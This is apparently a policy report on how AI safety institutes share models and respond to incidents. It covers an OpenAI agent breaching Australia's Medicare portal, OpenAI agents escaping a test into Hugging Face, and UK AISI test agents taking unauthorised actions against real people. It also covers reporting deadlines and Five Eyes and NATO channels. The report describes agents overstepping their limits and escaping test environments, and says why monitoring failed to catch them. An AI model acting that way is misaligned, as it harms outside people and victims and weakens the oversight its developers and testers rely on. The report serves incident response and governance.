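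### Whether withholding protects everyone

Supporters of a review-first policy can argue that it helps allies too. American companies make much of the world's software, so when they use a new model to fix their products, customers in every country benefit. Mozilla reported that a single release of its Firefox browser fixed 271 vulnerabilities that Mythos had found. A British hospital that uses Firefox benefited from those fixes whether or not UK AISI had access to the model.

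This argument applies only to shared software. American reviewers are unlikely to spend scarce time on a patient-records system used only in Britain, or on an Australian water company's control systems. Foreign defenders would have to check those systems themselves, or at least know what kind of attack to expect.

The other argument for withholding a model is the risk of leaks, but the strength of that argument depends on how many organisations already have the model. If each organisation independently has a 1% chance of leaking something harmful, the chance of at least one leak among n organisations is 1 − 0.99^n. Adding an eleventh organisation to a group of ten raises the risk from 9.6% to 10.5%. Adding one more to a group of 200, about the size of Glasswing in June, raises it from 86.6% to 86.7%. The 1% is invented, and an institute that tests dangerous abilities is not a typical user.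 UK AISI's accident in July also showed that a tester can endanger outsiders without leaking anything. That would have been a reasonable ground for caution, but the White House gave different reasons. Still, once 200 organisations have access, it is hard to justify excluding a government institute to prevent leaks.

Hostile states may also have other ways to get these capabilities. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of UK AISI, told The Guardian that AI companies' security would not stop an adversarial country from stealing their models, as Butcher reports. If Irving is right, withholding a model to keep it from a rival could leave allies knowing less about it than the rival does. ASD also warned in April that researchers had already used cheap, downloadable models to reproduce many of Mythos's techniques for finding flaws. It concluded that defenders could no longer assume attackers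 were many months behind.

Allies reply that they cannot prepare for what they have not seen. Australia's experience partly contradicts this. Its government told agencies that they could protect themselves without frontier models, and much of its advice would have been sensible whatever UK AISI had found, since installing updates promptly and separating networks help against most attackers. But Australian defenders learned from the British test which precautions had slowed the model down, and that it kept improving when it had more computing power. They could not have worked this out from general principles. An ally can manage without the model if it receives reliable findings, but it is much worse off with neither.

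The case for withholding a model from allied institutes is reasonable for a short time, while very few people have the model and American defenders are fixing software that everyone uses. It is weak for a model such as Opus 5.5, which went on general sale on 22 September. Keeping that model from UK AISI before release meant that British testers got it no earlier than British criminals, although the public version had safeguards. The White House could have kept most of the advantage of going first by sending its agencies' findings to UK AISI during the review, or by letting a few named British testers take part. It is unclear whether it did either.

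## The agent incidents of 2026 that crossed borders

Access to a model is little use to an institute that does not know an incident has happened. In mid-2026, AI agents entered or tried to enter other people's systems in three incidents that involved more than one country. In June, an OpenAI agent entered an Australian government portal. In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, an online library of models and data for AI researchers. That same month, agents that UK AISI was testing acted against real people on the internet. All three incidents began in tests or internal research, with some of the usual safeguards switched off.

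| | Medicare portal | Hugging Face | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it happened | 19 June in Australia (18 June in the US) | July | 25–28 July |
| Who noticed | OpenAI, by 12 August | Reportedly not OpenAI, which found out after the FBI | UK AISI's security team, 28 July |
| Who heard, and when | Services Australia, 10 September; cyber security centre, 15 September; Australia's institute, about 19 September | The FBI, then OpenAI; EU authorities at some point | GitHub, before 4 August; other affected parties |
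| Who investigated | Services Australia and ASD, then a government review | OpenAI; later a US Senate inquiry | UK AISI, with Anthropic and OpenAI |
| When the public learned | 24 September (23 September in New York) | By 24 July | 4 August |

### Three months before Australia's institute knew

Services Australia is the agency that runs Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the incident from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government gave parliament in November. Early on 19 June, Canberra time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get unpublished data from the national health statistics agency. It then found a way into Services Australia's Medicare statistics portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence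 that the agent reached patients' records.

Nobody seems to have noticed the intrusion for 54 days. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, during a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The company took another 29 days to tell Australia. Its email arrived at 2.42am on Thursday 10 September, in an inbox that Services Australia keeps for security tip-offs from the public. Staff first saw it almost 36 hours later, during a daily sweep on Friday afternoon. They began checking the claim on Monday and confirmed the weakness on Tuesday 15 September. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the Australian Cyber Security Centre, which is part of ASD, heard the same day.

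Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the breach nine days after the email, as did the prime minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator, who coordinates the government's response to major cyber incidents. That was about 92 days after the breach happened. OpenAI was responsible for 83 days of the delay and the Australian government for nine.

Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, revealed in New York that an OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian government system. According to Hall (2026), in *OpenAI’s agent hacking Australia is a warning for governments everywhere*, he complained that OpenAI had reported the breach to a generic public email address instead of using an official channel. His complaint is only partly fair, because the inbox was meant for outsiders reporting security flaws, and checking it once a day is too slow for urgent messages. Still,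 OpenAI could have telephoned, since it was reporting a break-in by its own agent.

The wording of the email probably slowed the response too. OpenAI described a "security vulnerability" that one of its models had identified and used, and Services Australia's staff treated it much like any other reported weakness. The prime minister's department's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found that the government had good procedures for malicious attacks, but that they were not designed for novel incidents like this one. Because officials were unsure how novel the incident was, they did not consider its wider implications early.

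ASD then helped with the forensic investigation, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's AI agent breached an Australian government system* (2026). Early reports suggested the agent had breached four government websites. Richard Marles, the acting prime minister, said it had used three of them normally, as any member of the public could. The documents match his account only loosely, since they show the agent trying to get non-public data from one of those three. An AI institute could have helped by reading the agent's records to see what it had attempted as well as what it had obtained. OpenAI held those records and had offered in its first email to provide evidence.

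Albanese also asked for urgent advice on whether to refer the matter to the Australian Federal Police. OpenAI apologised on 29 September and announced an Australian task force to prevent further incidents, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026). OpenAI will not face criminal penalties, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), which cites The Guardian.

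### Hugging Face, where the developer found out late

On 24 July, ASD (2026) published advice to Australian organisations about the Hugging Face incident. It told them to give agents as few permissions as possible, monitor them, and keep a way of stopping them. An agent from the same company had entered an Australian government portal five weeks earlier, but ASD had no way of knowing this and did not find out for more than seven weeks.

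OpenAI was measuring how well a combination of its models could hack when the models got out of their test environment and into Hugging Face's systems while looking for the solution to the test. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot*, people familiar with the investigation told Reuters that the agents were active for days and that OpenAI noticed only after someone had notified the FBI. Bloomberg's sources said that the attack itself took hours. On either account, the attack was probably over before a foreign institute could have arranged to help.

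In the Australian incident, the developer knew about the breach but the victim did not. In the Hugging Face incident, if Reuters' sources are right, the police knew before the developer did, so institutes that depend entirely on developers for news of incidents would have learned of it late. Institutes would also need to hear from victims, who normally report a break-in to the police or a cyber agency and may not know that an AI institute exists.

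The later investigations were voluntary, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief by Zaheed Kara from GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance. Kara thinks they produced concrete lessons about building safer systems but left important questions unanswered. In September, as part of a Senate investigation, US senator Josh Hawley gave OpenAI's chief executive until 1 October to answer questions about how the company had handled the breach.

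Other countries had good reason to want those answers. Institutes that download models from Hugging Face need to know whether an intruder could have altered them, and those that test agents need to know how these agents escaped. UK AISI had its own incident later that month.

### UK AISI's accident and its nine-week pause

UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how the institute ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare two simulated computer networks. The institute gave the agents open internet access and, as a trusted tester, had switched off the developers' misuse filters. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

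This activity began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, UK AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through an anonymity network. The team running the test started looking at the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour the institute had stopped all the runs and isolated the machines. UK AISI acknowledged that monitoring built for the test itself could have caught the behaviour sooner.

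Over the following hours and days, staff reviewed all 122 runs by hand and with automated scans. They notified GitHub, the American software platform where much of the activity had taken place, and worked with it to remove what the agents left behind and warn the users they contacted. According to Cyber Daily, the institute published its account on 4 August, a week after the alarm. A human reviewer outside the institute had rejected the most serious of the agents' attempts, and UK AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

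UK AISI was much faster than OpenAI, which took 83 days to report the Medicare breach. This is partly because UK AISI had only 122 recent runs to search, while OpenAI had billions. But the size of OpenAI's archive does not explain why it waited 29 days to report the breach after recording it.

After the accident, the institute immediately stopped all related evaluations and cut off its own staff's access to the most capable models. Most evaluations remained paused until around 1 October, about nine weeks after the alarm, while several teams worked on security with help from the National Cyber Security Centre. The planned changes included tighter control of internet access, monitoring that could block an agent's action as it happened, and checks that each task could be solved in the intended way. Misconfigured instructions had led some agents to conclude that they could not succeed without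 going beyond the task.

Some work continued during the pause. UK AISI tested OpenAI's Astra in early September and reported on 28 September how often the model made unauthorised attacks in simulations. Simulations allowed the institute to study the behaviour behind its accident without putting anyone outside at risk. On 23 October it published an analysis of why Mythos 5 had acted as it did.

The pause covered all 29 days between OpenAI recording the Medicare breach and reporting it. If OpenAI had told Australia immediately, and Australia had asked Britain for a specialist, the request would have reached an institute where several teams were busy with the institute's own security. It would also have reached the people with the most recent experience of working out what an agent had done on the open internet.

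### Each government turned to its own cyber agency

In both incidents that affected a government body, the extra expertise came from that body's own country. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped UK AISI, and the Australian Signals Directorate helped Services Australia. Six Australian bodies, including the country's AI Safety Institute, carried out the later review. These agencies have staff with the right clearances, answer to the same government and already deal with break-ins, so it made sense to start with them.

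UK AISI names GitHub, METR, Anthropic and OpenAI as the outside organisations it contacted or planned to work with. Anthropic and OpenAI supplied the models and could help explain their behaviour. METR, an American nonprofit, was to carry out an independent review, and in August it and UK AISI were still settling the scope. Nothing in UK AISI's report suggests that it asked another institute for people, tools or analysis, though it could easily have phoned one without mentioning it.

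UK AISI looked abroad for help, but to a private organisation, METR. This was a sensible choice, as METR uses Inspect and could probably read the institute's logs without much preparation. It may also look more independent than an allied institute that wants to stay on good terms with the UK government. But a partner institute's staff run similar tests, so if they had done the review, they could also have checked their own systems for the same weaknesses.

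Other institutes could have taken on some of the remaining work. UK AISI said it was auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour it might have missed, and several teams could have divided the old transcripts fairly easily. A partner with a secure enough site could also have run some of the paused cyber tests. But UK AISI had been using versions of models that were not on sale, with their filters off, so Anthropic and OpenAI would have had to agree before anyone else could use them. The transcripts also contained details of attempted attacks on real people.

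UK AISI and Australia's institute agreed in May to work together on good practice in evaluation and to share research findings. Less than four weeks later, an OpenAI agent entered the Medicare portal. The agreement could cover advice on interpreting an agent's records. UK AISI had been investigating its own accident for more than seven weeks by the time Australia's institute heard about the breach.

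Australia's review recommended seeking expertise mainly from AI companies. Its first recommendation was that the government explore secondments, staff exchanges and technical placements with frontier AI developers, and take part in relevant international initiatives. Developers know their models best, but a specialist on loan from OpenAI would have been awkwardly placed to advise on whether OpenAI had told Australia everything. A specialist from another AI safety institute could have given a more independent view.

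### Who has to report an incident, and to whom

In August 2026 neither Australia nor Britain required AI developers to report such incidents. Rules elsewhere required developers to report to the authority that had made the rule.

| Place | Status | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | In force, with details in a code of practice that developers sign voluntarily | 2 to 15 days depending on the harm; 5 days for a serious cyber security breach | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
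| California | In force since January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
| New York | From 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | State authorities |
| Australia | Legislation planned for 2027 | To be decided | The Australian government |
| United Kingdom | No duty | None | None |

The United States may also get a federal reporting duty. On 9 October, President Trump's AI task force said developers must report security incidents involving their models. This statement is weaker than a law, but companies that depend on the government's goodwill may well comply.

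Existing reporting rules can leave out serious incidents. Kara notes that Californian officials did not think the Hugging Face break-in met their threshold for mandatory reporting. The state's law is mostly about death, injury and catastrophic risk, so the Medicare breach would probably have fallen below the threshold too. Kara recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. A rule that did not cover training, evaluation and internal use could leave out all three of these incidents.

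Even Kara's proposal would leave a gap, because its duties apply to developers. UK AISI is a government tester, and its agents attacked people outside the institute during a test that no developer was in charge of. The institute disclosed the accident voluntarily. Governments that write reporting rules for companies could reasonably apply them to their own institutes too.

OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face incident. The EU's AI Office belongs to the network, so at least one member is entitled to reports of serious incidents from developers. But the Office has no duty to alert the other members, and the AI Act's confidentiality rules limit what it may tell institutes that are not regulators. California's emergency office may pass reports to the federal government, but state law has no similar provision for foreign governments. An institute in another affected country could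 therefore be unaware of a report filed in Brussels or Sacramento.

Australia's planned duty would address this by requiring developers to tell the Australian government directly. That would have helped with the Medicare breach, where OpenAI knew which country was affected. It would work less well if an agent had accessed systems in a dozen countries, because the developer would have to identify every victim and follow each country's rules. Computer emergency teams already pass warnings between countries and could do the same for AI incidents that are reported to them.

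An international agreement might eventually fill the gap. Australia and 21 other countries called for global oversight of AI on 21 September, two days before Albanese disclosed the breach. In Britain, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the lack of mandatory incident reporting among ten gaps in the country's framework. The committee is also collecting evidence on a global convention on AI safety, which it hopes Britain can secure during its G20 presidency in 2027. A duty to warn other affected countries would be useful in such a convention.

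### How much a deadline would have helped

Suppose each existing deadline had applied to the Medicare breach and had run from 12 August, when OpenAI had a record of it.

| Deadline | Latest date for the report | Days gained |
|---|---|---|
| 72 hours (New York) | 15 August | 26 |
| 5 days (EU, serious cyber security breach) | 17 August | 24 |
| 15 days (California) | 27 August | 14 |
| None (what happened) | 10 September | 0 |

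Any of these deadlines would have been a real improvement. Some researchers want notification within 24 to 48 hours, a day or two sooner than New York's rule requires. But none of these deadlines would have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI recorded the breach, because they all run from when the developer learns of it. Better monitoring could have saved more time than the strictest deadline. Ax Sharma, head of research at Manifold Security, said that if OpenAI could not see its own agent probing someone else's system in real time, other organisations should assume that they can't see theirs either without dedicated monitoring.

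Deadlines also work badly if companies are afraid to report. Kara suggests piloting safe harbours, which would give developers some legal protection in return for early and candid reports. Australia is considering such protections, but also a criminal offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent their models from causing harm. These measures could conflict, because a company at risk of prosecution may spend weeks on legal review before sending its first email, but without any legal risk it may not look very hard for incidents.

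The AI researcher Toby Walsh supports criminal liability because he thinks the companies are so rich that it is "almost impossible to fine them enough". A compromise would be to protect a company for what it reports promptly and punish it for what it hides. The protection would also have to apply abroad, because developers would be less candid with Australia if they expected a foreign government to use their reports against them.

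### Speed, recognition and spare capacity

Studies of crisis management often distinguish between noticing an event, recognising what kind of event it is, and finding the people to deal with it. Commentators on these incidents disagree about which step was the main problem.

Security executives mostly emphasise speed. Andrew Rubin of Illumio told Axios that an attack can now do its harm before the victim can notice and react. Chris Krebs, a former head of the American cyber agency CISA, wants boards to be able to say whether they could spot an AI agent in their network and shut it down quickly. The emphasis on speed fits the Hugging Face incident well. UK AISI's accident supports Krebs's point, because the institute needed only an hour once it had seen the problem. But speed of response matters less to the Medicare breach, because the agent apparently did its work in about an hour one morning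 in June, and a faster emergency team in September could not have stopped it.

PM&C emphasises recognition, and the emails from Canberra largely support this. Technical staff confirmed the weakness within five days, including a weekend, but the news took another four days to reach the AI Safety Institute. UK AISI did not have this difficulty because the people running the test knew what the agents were supposed to be doing. But slow recognition in Canberra explains only nine of the 92 days. The rest of the delay was at OpenAI, which first failed to notice the breach and then failed to report it.

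Pooling is meant to relieve a shortage of skilled people, but such a shortage does not seem to have caused the main delays in any of the three cases. Extra staff from abroad would have arrived months late for the Medicare breach and probably days late for the Hugging Face incident. UK AISI contained its own accident before anyone from abroad could have set out to help.

Pooling would have been more useful in the weeks that followed. Somebody had to read the transcripts, search old tests for similar behaviour, find out whether other companies' models would do the same, and keep essential evaluations going while UK AISI's were paused. This work resembles what the institutes practised in their joint exercises, and it can wait a few days for a legal agreement. These incidents allowed time for that, but an agent that was still spreading while officials argued about access would require skilled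 people immediately. None of the three cases tested whether another institute could supply them.

The institutes also need to hear about incidents sooner, which could take very little effort. Each government could tell its cyber agencies and departments to contact the national institute as soon as a report mentions an AI model acting on its own, as OpenAI's email did. Under that rule, Australia's institute could have known on the afternoon of Friday 11 September, eight days earlier than it did and before the working day had begun in London.

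## Five Eyes and NATO as channels for AI emergencies

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said in their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that they had promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. British officials had already heard through the classified channels between American and British agencies, which are decades older than the network of AI institutes.

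### Who heard, and when

Public-key cryptography, which protects most internet traffic, relies on calculations that are easy to do but very hard to undo. For example, a computer can multiply two large prime numbers instantly, but recovering them from the result could take longer than anyone can wait. A mathematical weakness is a shortcut for undoing such a calculation. No patch can remove it, so organisations have to switch to a different algorithm. Cryptographers have already designed replacements, known as post-quantum cryptography, to withstand future quantum computers. The companies said the new weaknesses do not affect the American post-quantum standards. Neither the companies nor the governments have named the algorithms at risk.

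| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| "In recent months" | Anthropic and OpenAI find the weaknesses and tell the US government |
| Unknown, by 3 December | Britain's cyber agency hears from its American partner |
| 30 November | Anthropic publishes a separate finding about post-quantum cryptography |
| 2 December | US agencies warn the public without naming the companies |
| 3 December | Britain's cyber agency confirms that the discovery is real |
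| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI identify themselves as the finders |

The companies are withholding the exact dates of their discoveries, so it is impossible to tell how long American officials knew before telling Britain, or how long both governments knew before telling the public.

*UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told journalists that the NCSC had learned of the discovery through classified channels. He described it as new and valid, but said that questions about who had made it were "for NSA", the US National Security Agency. British mathematicians may have checked the result themselves or accepted the American assessment. This matters for pooling expertise because the two countries would have shared the analysis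 as well as the news only in the first case.

The public warnings were confusing. Anthropic's finding of 30 November was a theoretical attack on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind some of the new post-quantum standards. American agencies issued their own warning two days later, and *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that it was unclear whether they meant the same research. The agencies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat", but the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to immediately speed up their move to new algorithms. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that even security experts struggled to judge the danger. The price of Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply.

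Whitehouse cleared up part of the confusion on 3 December by explaining that the discovery was unrelated to Anthropic's lattice research. He also said he did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery. The NCSC could give British organisations this reassurance only because its American partner had briefed it.

Anthropic had handled the lattice finding more openly. It showed the result to a group of outside cryptographers and the US government, then published it. Independent cryptographers soon said the attack was impractical. They could not check the secret weaknesses in the same way, so the public had to rely on the companies and a few government agencies.

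### Which allies and institutes took part

Britain is the only ally known to have received a briefing. Australia and Canada also issued advice, but their agencies could have written it after reading the American announcement.

| Five Eyes country | First public response | Private briefing | Target for the most important systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2 December | Yes, from the companies | 2030, or 2031 for digital signatures |
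| United Kingdom | 3 December | Yes, from its US partner | End of 2030 |
| Canada | By 5 December | Unknown | 2031 |
| Australia | Soon after the US warning | Unknown | Detailed transition plan by the end of 2026 |
| New Zealand | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Advances in artificial intelligence reinforce the need to prepare* (2026) tells Canadians they can keep trusting the encryption they use. It describes research that "could affect" some types of cryptography, which is more tentative than Whitehouse's statement that the discovery is valid. The Canadian centre may have known less than the British or chosen milder words.

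At least one private company learned something in confidence. Information Age's *'Do not ignore this'* (2026) quotes Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, as saying, "Yes, we were briefed on something." Cloudflare was one of eight technology companies that publicly supported the American warning. Briefing it made sense because it runs systems that many websites use and can upgrade their encryption itself, which a foreign AI institute could not have done.

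No AI institute appears in the companies' statement or in press accounts of the American and British warnings. US CAISI may have had a private role, because it tests unreleased models and its parent agency, NIST, publishes the post-quantum standards. UK AISI may also have heard from the NCSC. But in public, cyber and intelligence officials handled the case. The White House circulated the companies' statement alongside one from Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence.

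This emergency was unusual because few organisations had to act by the next morning, since replacing their cryptography takes years. But ministers had to decide within hours what to tell the public. For that they needed a trustworthy judgement of how bad the discovery was, which the British government got from Five Eyes.

### How Five Eyes sharing works

Five Eyes grew out of a 1946 agreement between Britain and the United States to share signals intelligence, meaning information from intercepted communications. Canada, Australia and New Zealand joined over the following decade. The countries' signals intelligence agencies share much of this information directly, without a diplomatic request for each item.

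In four of the five countries, the national cyber security centre belongs to the signals intelligence agency. Britain's NCSC, for example, is part of GCHQ, the NSA's long-standing partner, so an American warning about a cyber threat can reach the organisation that advises British hospitals and banks without leaving the intelligence system. The exception is the United States, where the main civilian cyber agency, CISA, is separate from the NSA, though the two often issue advice together.

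The partners also have compatible security clearances. A British agency can confirm an employee's clearance to an American host, so the host does not normally have to start a new investigation. The NSA and GCHQ have long posted staff to each other, while the British and American AI institutes have only discussed standing exchanges. A posted specialist knows the host's systems and can call colleagues at home. But an AI evaluator without the right clearance cannot simply join such an exchange during an emergency.

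Reports travel over secure networks, each with a marking showing who may read it. An American report marked for release to all five partners can go to all of them at once. One marked "NOFORN" (no foreign nationals) must stay with Americans unless its originator changes the marking. Originator control is slow when recipients must ask before each onward transfer, but it can be fast if the originator approves a whole group of readers from the start.

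In the hospital case, suppose the NSA learned which model the agent was using and marked its report for release to all five partners. The NCSC could read the report within minutes and could probably show it to cleared staff at UK AISI who needed it for their work. But the NCSC would need American permission to send it to Japan's institute, even if the agent was stealing passwords in Japanese hospitals.

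To receive a sensitive report, an institute needs cleared staff and a secure place to read it. Britain and Canada decided in October 2026 to use Five Eyes channels for sensitive reports under their AI security partnership. This makes sensible use of equipment the two governments already have. It also means the intelligence agencies may have to carry messages for the institutes, since the Canadian institute is part of the innovation department.

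The five countries have also cooperated publicly on AI. Their cyber agencies published joint advice on deploying AI systems securely in April 2024, and in June 2026 the partners issued a joint call on AI and cyber risk. Joint advice helps the organisations that read it, and writing it gives staff practice in agreeing on a technical message, but it does not settle who would send an AI specialist to whom. In December the partners' agencies published separate statements, so organisations working in several countries had to compare slightly different advice.

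### What NATO can offer

NATO's 32 members have a formal procedure for discussing emergencies. Under Article 4 of the alliance's treaty, any member that believes its security is under threat can ask the others to consult. It does not have to show that anyone attacked it, which could be useful in an AI incident, when nobody yet knows whether someone is directing an AI agent or the agent has strayed from its task. Poland asked for consultations on 10 September 2025, after Russian drones entered its airspace, and the allies met that day. Estonia asked nine days later, over Russian fighter jets, and the allies met four days after that.

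Consultation within NATO does not commit any ally to send help. The allies have agreed that a serious cyberattack could trigger Article 5, the promise of collective defence, but they would decide case by case. Article 5 covers armed attacks, so it would be a poor fit for an AI agent that escaped from a company's test.

NATO's practical cyber help is closer to what the institutes might need. The alliance has rapid reaction teams on standby to assist a member if the allies approve. In 2023 the allies also launched the Virtual Cyber Incident Support Capability. A member facing serious malicious cyber activity can use it to request help, and other members can offer it, mostly remotely. Help is voluntary, as it would be among the institutes, but members know where to send a request.

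The responders are mainly network defenders. In the hospital case, they could look for stolen passwords, close the routes the agent had used and help restore the systems. They would probably need an AI evaluator to find out whether other companies' models would behave the same way, or whether the developer's fix could be defeated.

NATO also practises for surprises, which the institutes have not done in their joint testing. In Locked Shields, an annual exercise run by a NATO-accredited cyber centre in Tallinn, national teams defend simulated computer systems against live attacks while dealing with legal questions and the press. Nearly 4,000 people from about 40 countries took part in 2025. Australia, Japan and Korea belong to the Tallinn centre but not to NATO, so the exercise could bring together more of the AI institutes' network than NATO could. An institute could add an AI agent to one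 of these simulations to learn how quickly its staff can explain the agent's behaviour to teams defending against an attack.

NATO's work on AI has mostly concerned military use. In its revised AI strategy of 2024, NATO called for an alliance-wide system for testing and evaluating AI, partly through affiliated test centres. In 2025 it bought a version of Palantir's Maven, software that helps commanders make sense of battlefield data. Neither was meant for an emergency at an AI company, and NATO does not appear to have set up an arrangement for one in 2025 or 2026.

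Differences in access to models would make such an arrangement difficult. Two days before NATO leaders met in Ankara in July 2026, *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Washington was deciding which allies could use the most capable hacking models. At first, only a few countries, including Britain, had been allowed to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Stanciuc expected the summit's official programme to barely mention the dispute. If the allies sent a joint team to the hospitals, some of its members might never have used the model behind the attack.

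### Which members of the network belong

Five Eyes and NATO together include half of the AI network's members.

| Network member | Five Eyes | NATO | Other relevant link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Yes | No | NATO partner; belongs to the Tallinn cyber centre |
| Canada | Yes | Yes | None needed |
| European Union | No | No | 23 of its 27 countries are in NATO; EU and NATO cyber teams have had an information-sharing arrangement since 2016 |
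| France | No | Yes | None needed for NATO |
| Japan | No | No | NATO partner; belongs to the Tallinn cyber centre |
| Kenya | No | No | None known |
| Republic of Korea | No | No | NATO partner; belongs to the Tallinn cyber centre |
| Singapore | No | No | None known |
| United Kingdom | Yes | Yes | None needed |
| United States | Yes | Yes | None needed |

New Zealand is in Five Eyes but not in the international network of AI safety institutes, so it could receive a classified warning about a model and have no institute there to help interpret it.

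The network's ten members form 45 possible pairs. Five Eyes and NATO each connect six pairs, but three of these are the same, so only nine pairs, or 20%, share either channel. The rest would have to rely on separate agreements between governments, the AI network itself, or the civilian networks that cyber emergency teams use.

A group that met only through Five Eyes would leave out network members including Singapore, Korea and Japan, which have their own test systems, and Kenya, whose staff would be needed if an agent was deceiving people in Kiswahili.

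The EU has a different problem. Its AI Office can demand information from developers, which no Five Eyes institute can, but it is outside both Five Eyes and NATO. French officials might hear something through NATO and be unable to pass it to the AI Office. *The US encryption push unnerves Europe's cybersecurity apparatus* (Clark and Roussi, 2026) reports that European officials and researchers worry about having to rely on American intelligence agencies as the final judges of their digital security. The December case gives them reason to worry, because European governments could not learn from any public statement which algorithms were at risk.

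### Speed, secrecy and a small membership

Five Eyes would be most useful in the first few hours of an AI emergency, because its agencies know whom to call, can prove that a message is genuine and can discuss secrets immediately. If OpenAI had told the NSA about the Medicare breach instead of emailing a tip-off inbox, the NSA could have called its partner agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, the same day.

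That would have helped only if the NSA had considered the matter urgent. The channel can shorten only the time it takes to pass information between agencies, not the weeks before a company notices or reports an incident.

Secrecy also has value. A working attack on common cryptography would help criminals and hostile states, and even the name of the algorithm might tell other researchers where to look. The companies pointed out that labs outside America are doing this research too. The risk of leaks is a reason to tell few people at first. NATO, with 32 members, would be a poor channel for the details of an unfixed weakness, but a good one for telling governments that they should start replacing the algorithm.

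The argument for sharing information with only a few allies weakens once other countries are under attack. If the hospital agent were active in Britain, Canada, Japan and Kenya, only Britain and Canada could receive a Five Eyes report. Leaving the Japanese and Kenyan hospitals uninformed would do little to protect a secret that the agent was already revealing on their networks. It might also harm the British and Canadian investigation, since the agent's records in Tokyo could contain evidence missing from those in London.

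Membership of Five Eyes does not guarantee access to models. The American hold on new models affected Britain in 2026 despite eighty years of intelligence sharing. The partners may be willing to share a model's findings with one another but not the model itself.

### Too few people who can test a model

The NSA and GCHQ employ many mathematicians, so they were the right places to judge a cryptographic weakness. They would be less prepared for some other AI emergencies. A specialist in codes or computer intrusions may not know how to tell whether a model refused a task or could not do it, or how much its behaviour changes with different instructions, both of which UK AISI's staff assess every week.

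The gap is smaller in the United States than elsewhere. NSA experts reviewed OpenAI's o1 with US CAISI in 2024, and American agencies have since tested Mythos for cyber defence and espionage. *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute* (Constantin, 2026) cites an Axios report that NSA oversight of unreleased models works like "a secret regulatory regime". The administration has reportedly rejected or pulled back several models. If the NSA is becoming the main American reviewer of new models, an intelligence agency will hold much of the knowledge that allies would want in a crisis. GCHQ might then learn things about a model that UK AISI could not get from US CAISI.

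AI evaluators could have helped in December. Anthropic and OpenAI said they were strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop attacks on widely used cryptography. UK AISI has years of experience in breaking such safeguards and could have checked whether the new ones worked. It could also have tested whether a freely downloadable model could find the same cryptographic weaknesses, which would have given governments a better idea of how much time they had.

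Evaluators running the second test would need security clearance, because they would have to know the weakness to recognise a correct attack when a model produced one. They would also have to run the test on isolated machines and keep the transcripts classified, because anyone who obtained the transcript of a successful run could use it as instructions for the attack. Two or three cleared evaluators at each Five Eyes institute might be enough to design such a test. They could then give uncleared colleagues the parts of the work that did not reveal the target, such as testing safeguards against older, publicly known attacks.

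### Findings that do not leave the intelligence agencies

Intelligence agencies defend their own country's networks and break into those of others. A newly discovered weakness is useful for both, so an agency may be tempted to keep it secret. The United States and Britain each have a process for deciding whether to disclose a weakness or keep using it, but officials make most of these decisions in private.

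Keeping a known weakness secret can badly hurt an ally. The NSA reportedly knew about a flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years before it warned the company. In April 2017, a month after Microsoft released a fix, hackers published the agency's tool for exploiting the flaw. The WannaCry attack used the tool in May and disrupted about a third of the hospital trusts in England, where many computers lacked the fix. If the NSA had disclosed the flaw earlier, the trusts would have had more time to install the fix.

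In December 2026 the NSA issued a general public warning, with advice that would protect allies as well as Americans. It told operators of sensitive networks to remove several encryption methods that it had never approved for them, but did not say that any had been broken. The NCSC kept its existing deadlines, and its *Cryptographic agility* (2026) urged organisations to keep pace with faster change in cryptography. A hospital administrator could conclude that upgrades were urgent, but had no way of knowing which system to upgrade first.

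Government control over the findings may grow. Geller (2026), in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions*, reports that large companies and independent experts oppose proposed limits on this kind of research because they think limits would harm national security. Limits would also harm allies' security, because fewer people outside the agencies could confirm a warning and foreign institutes would have less published work to learn from.

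Findings can also be delayed without anyone deciding to keep them secret. News of the Medicare breach was held up for four days between Australia's cyber centre and its AI institute, even though it had arrived in an ordinary email. A classified report from a foreign partner would be harder to pass on.

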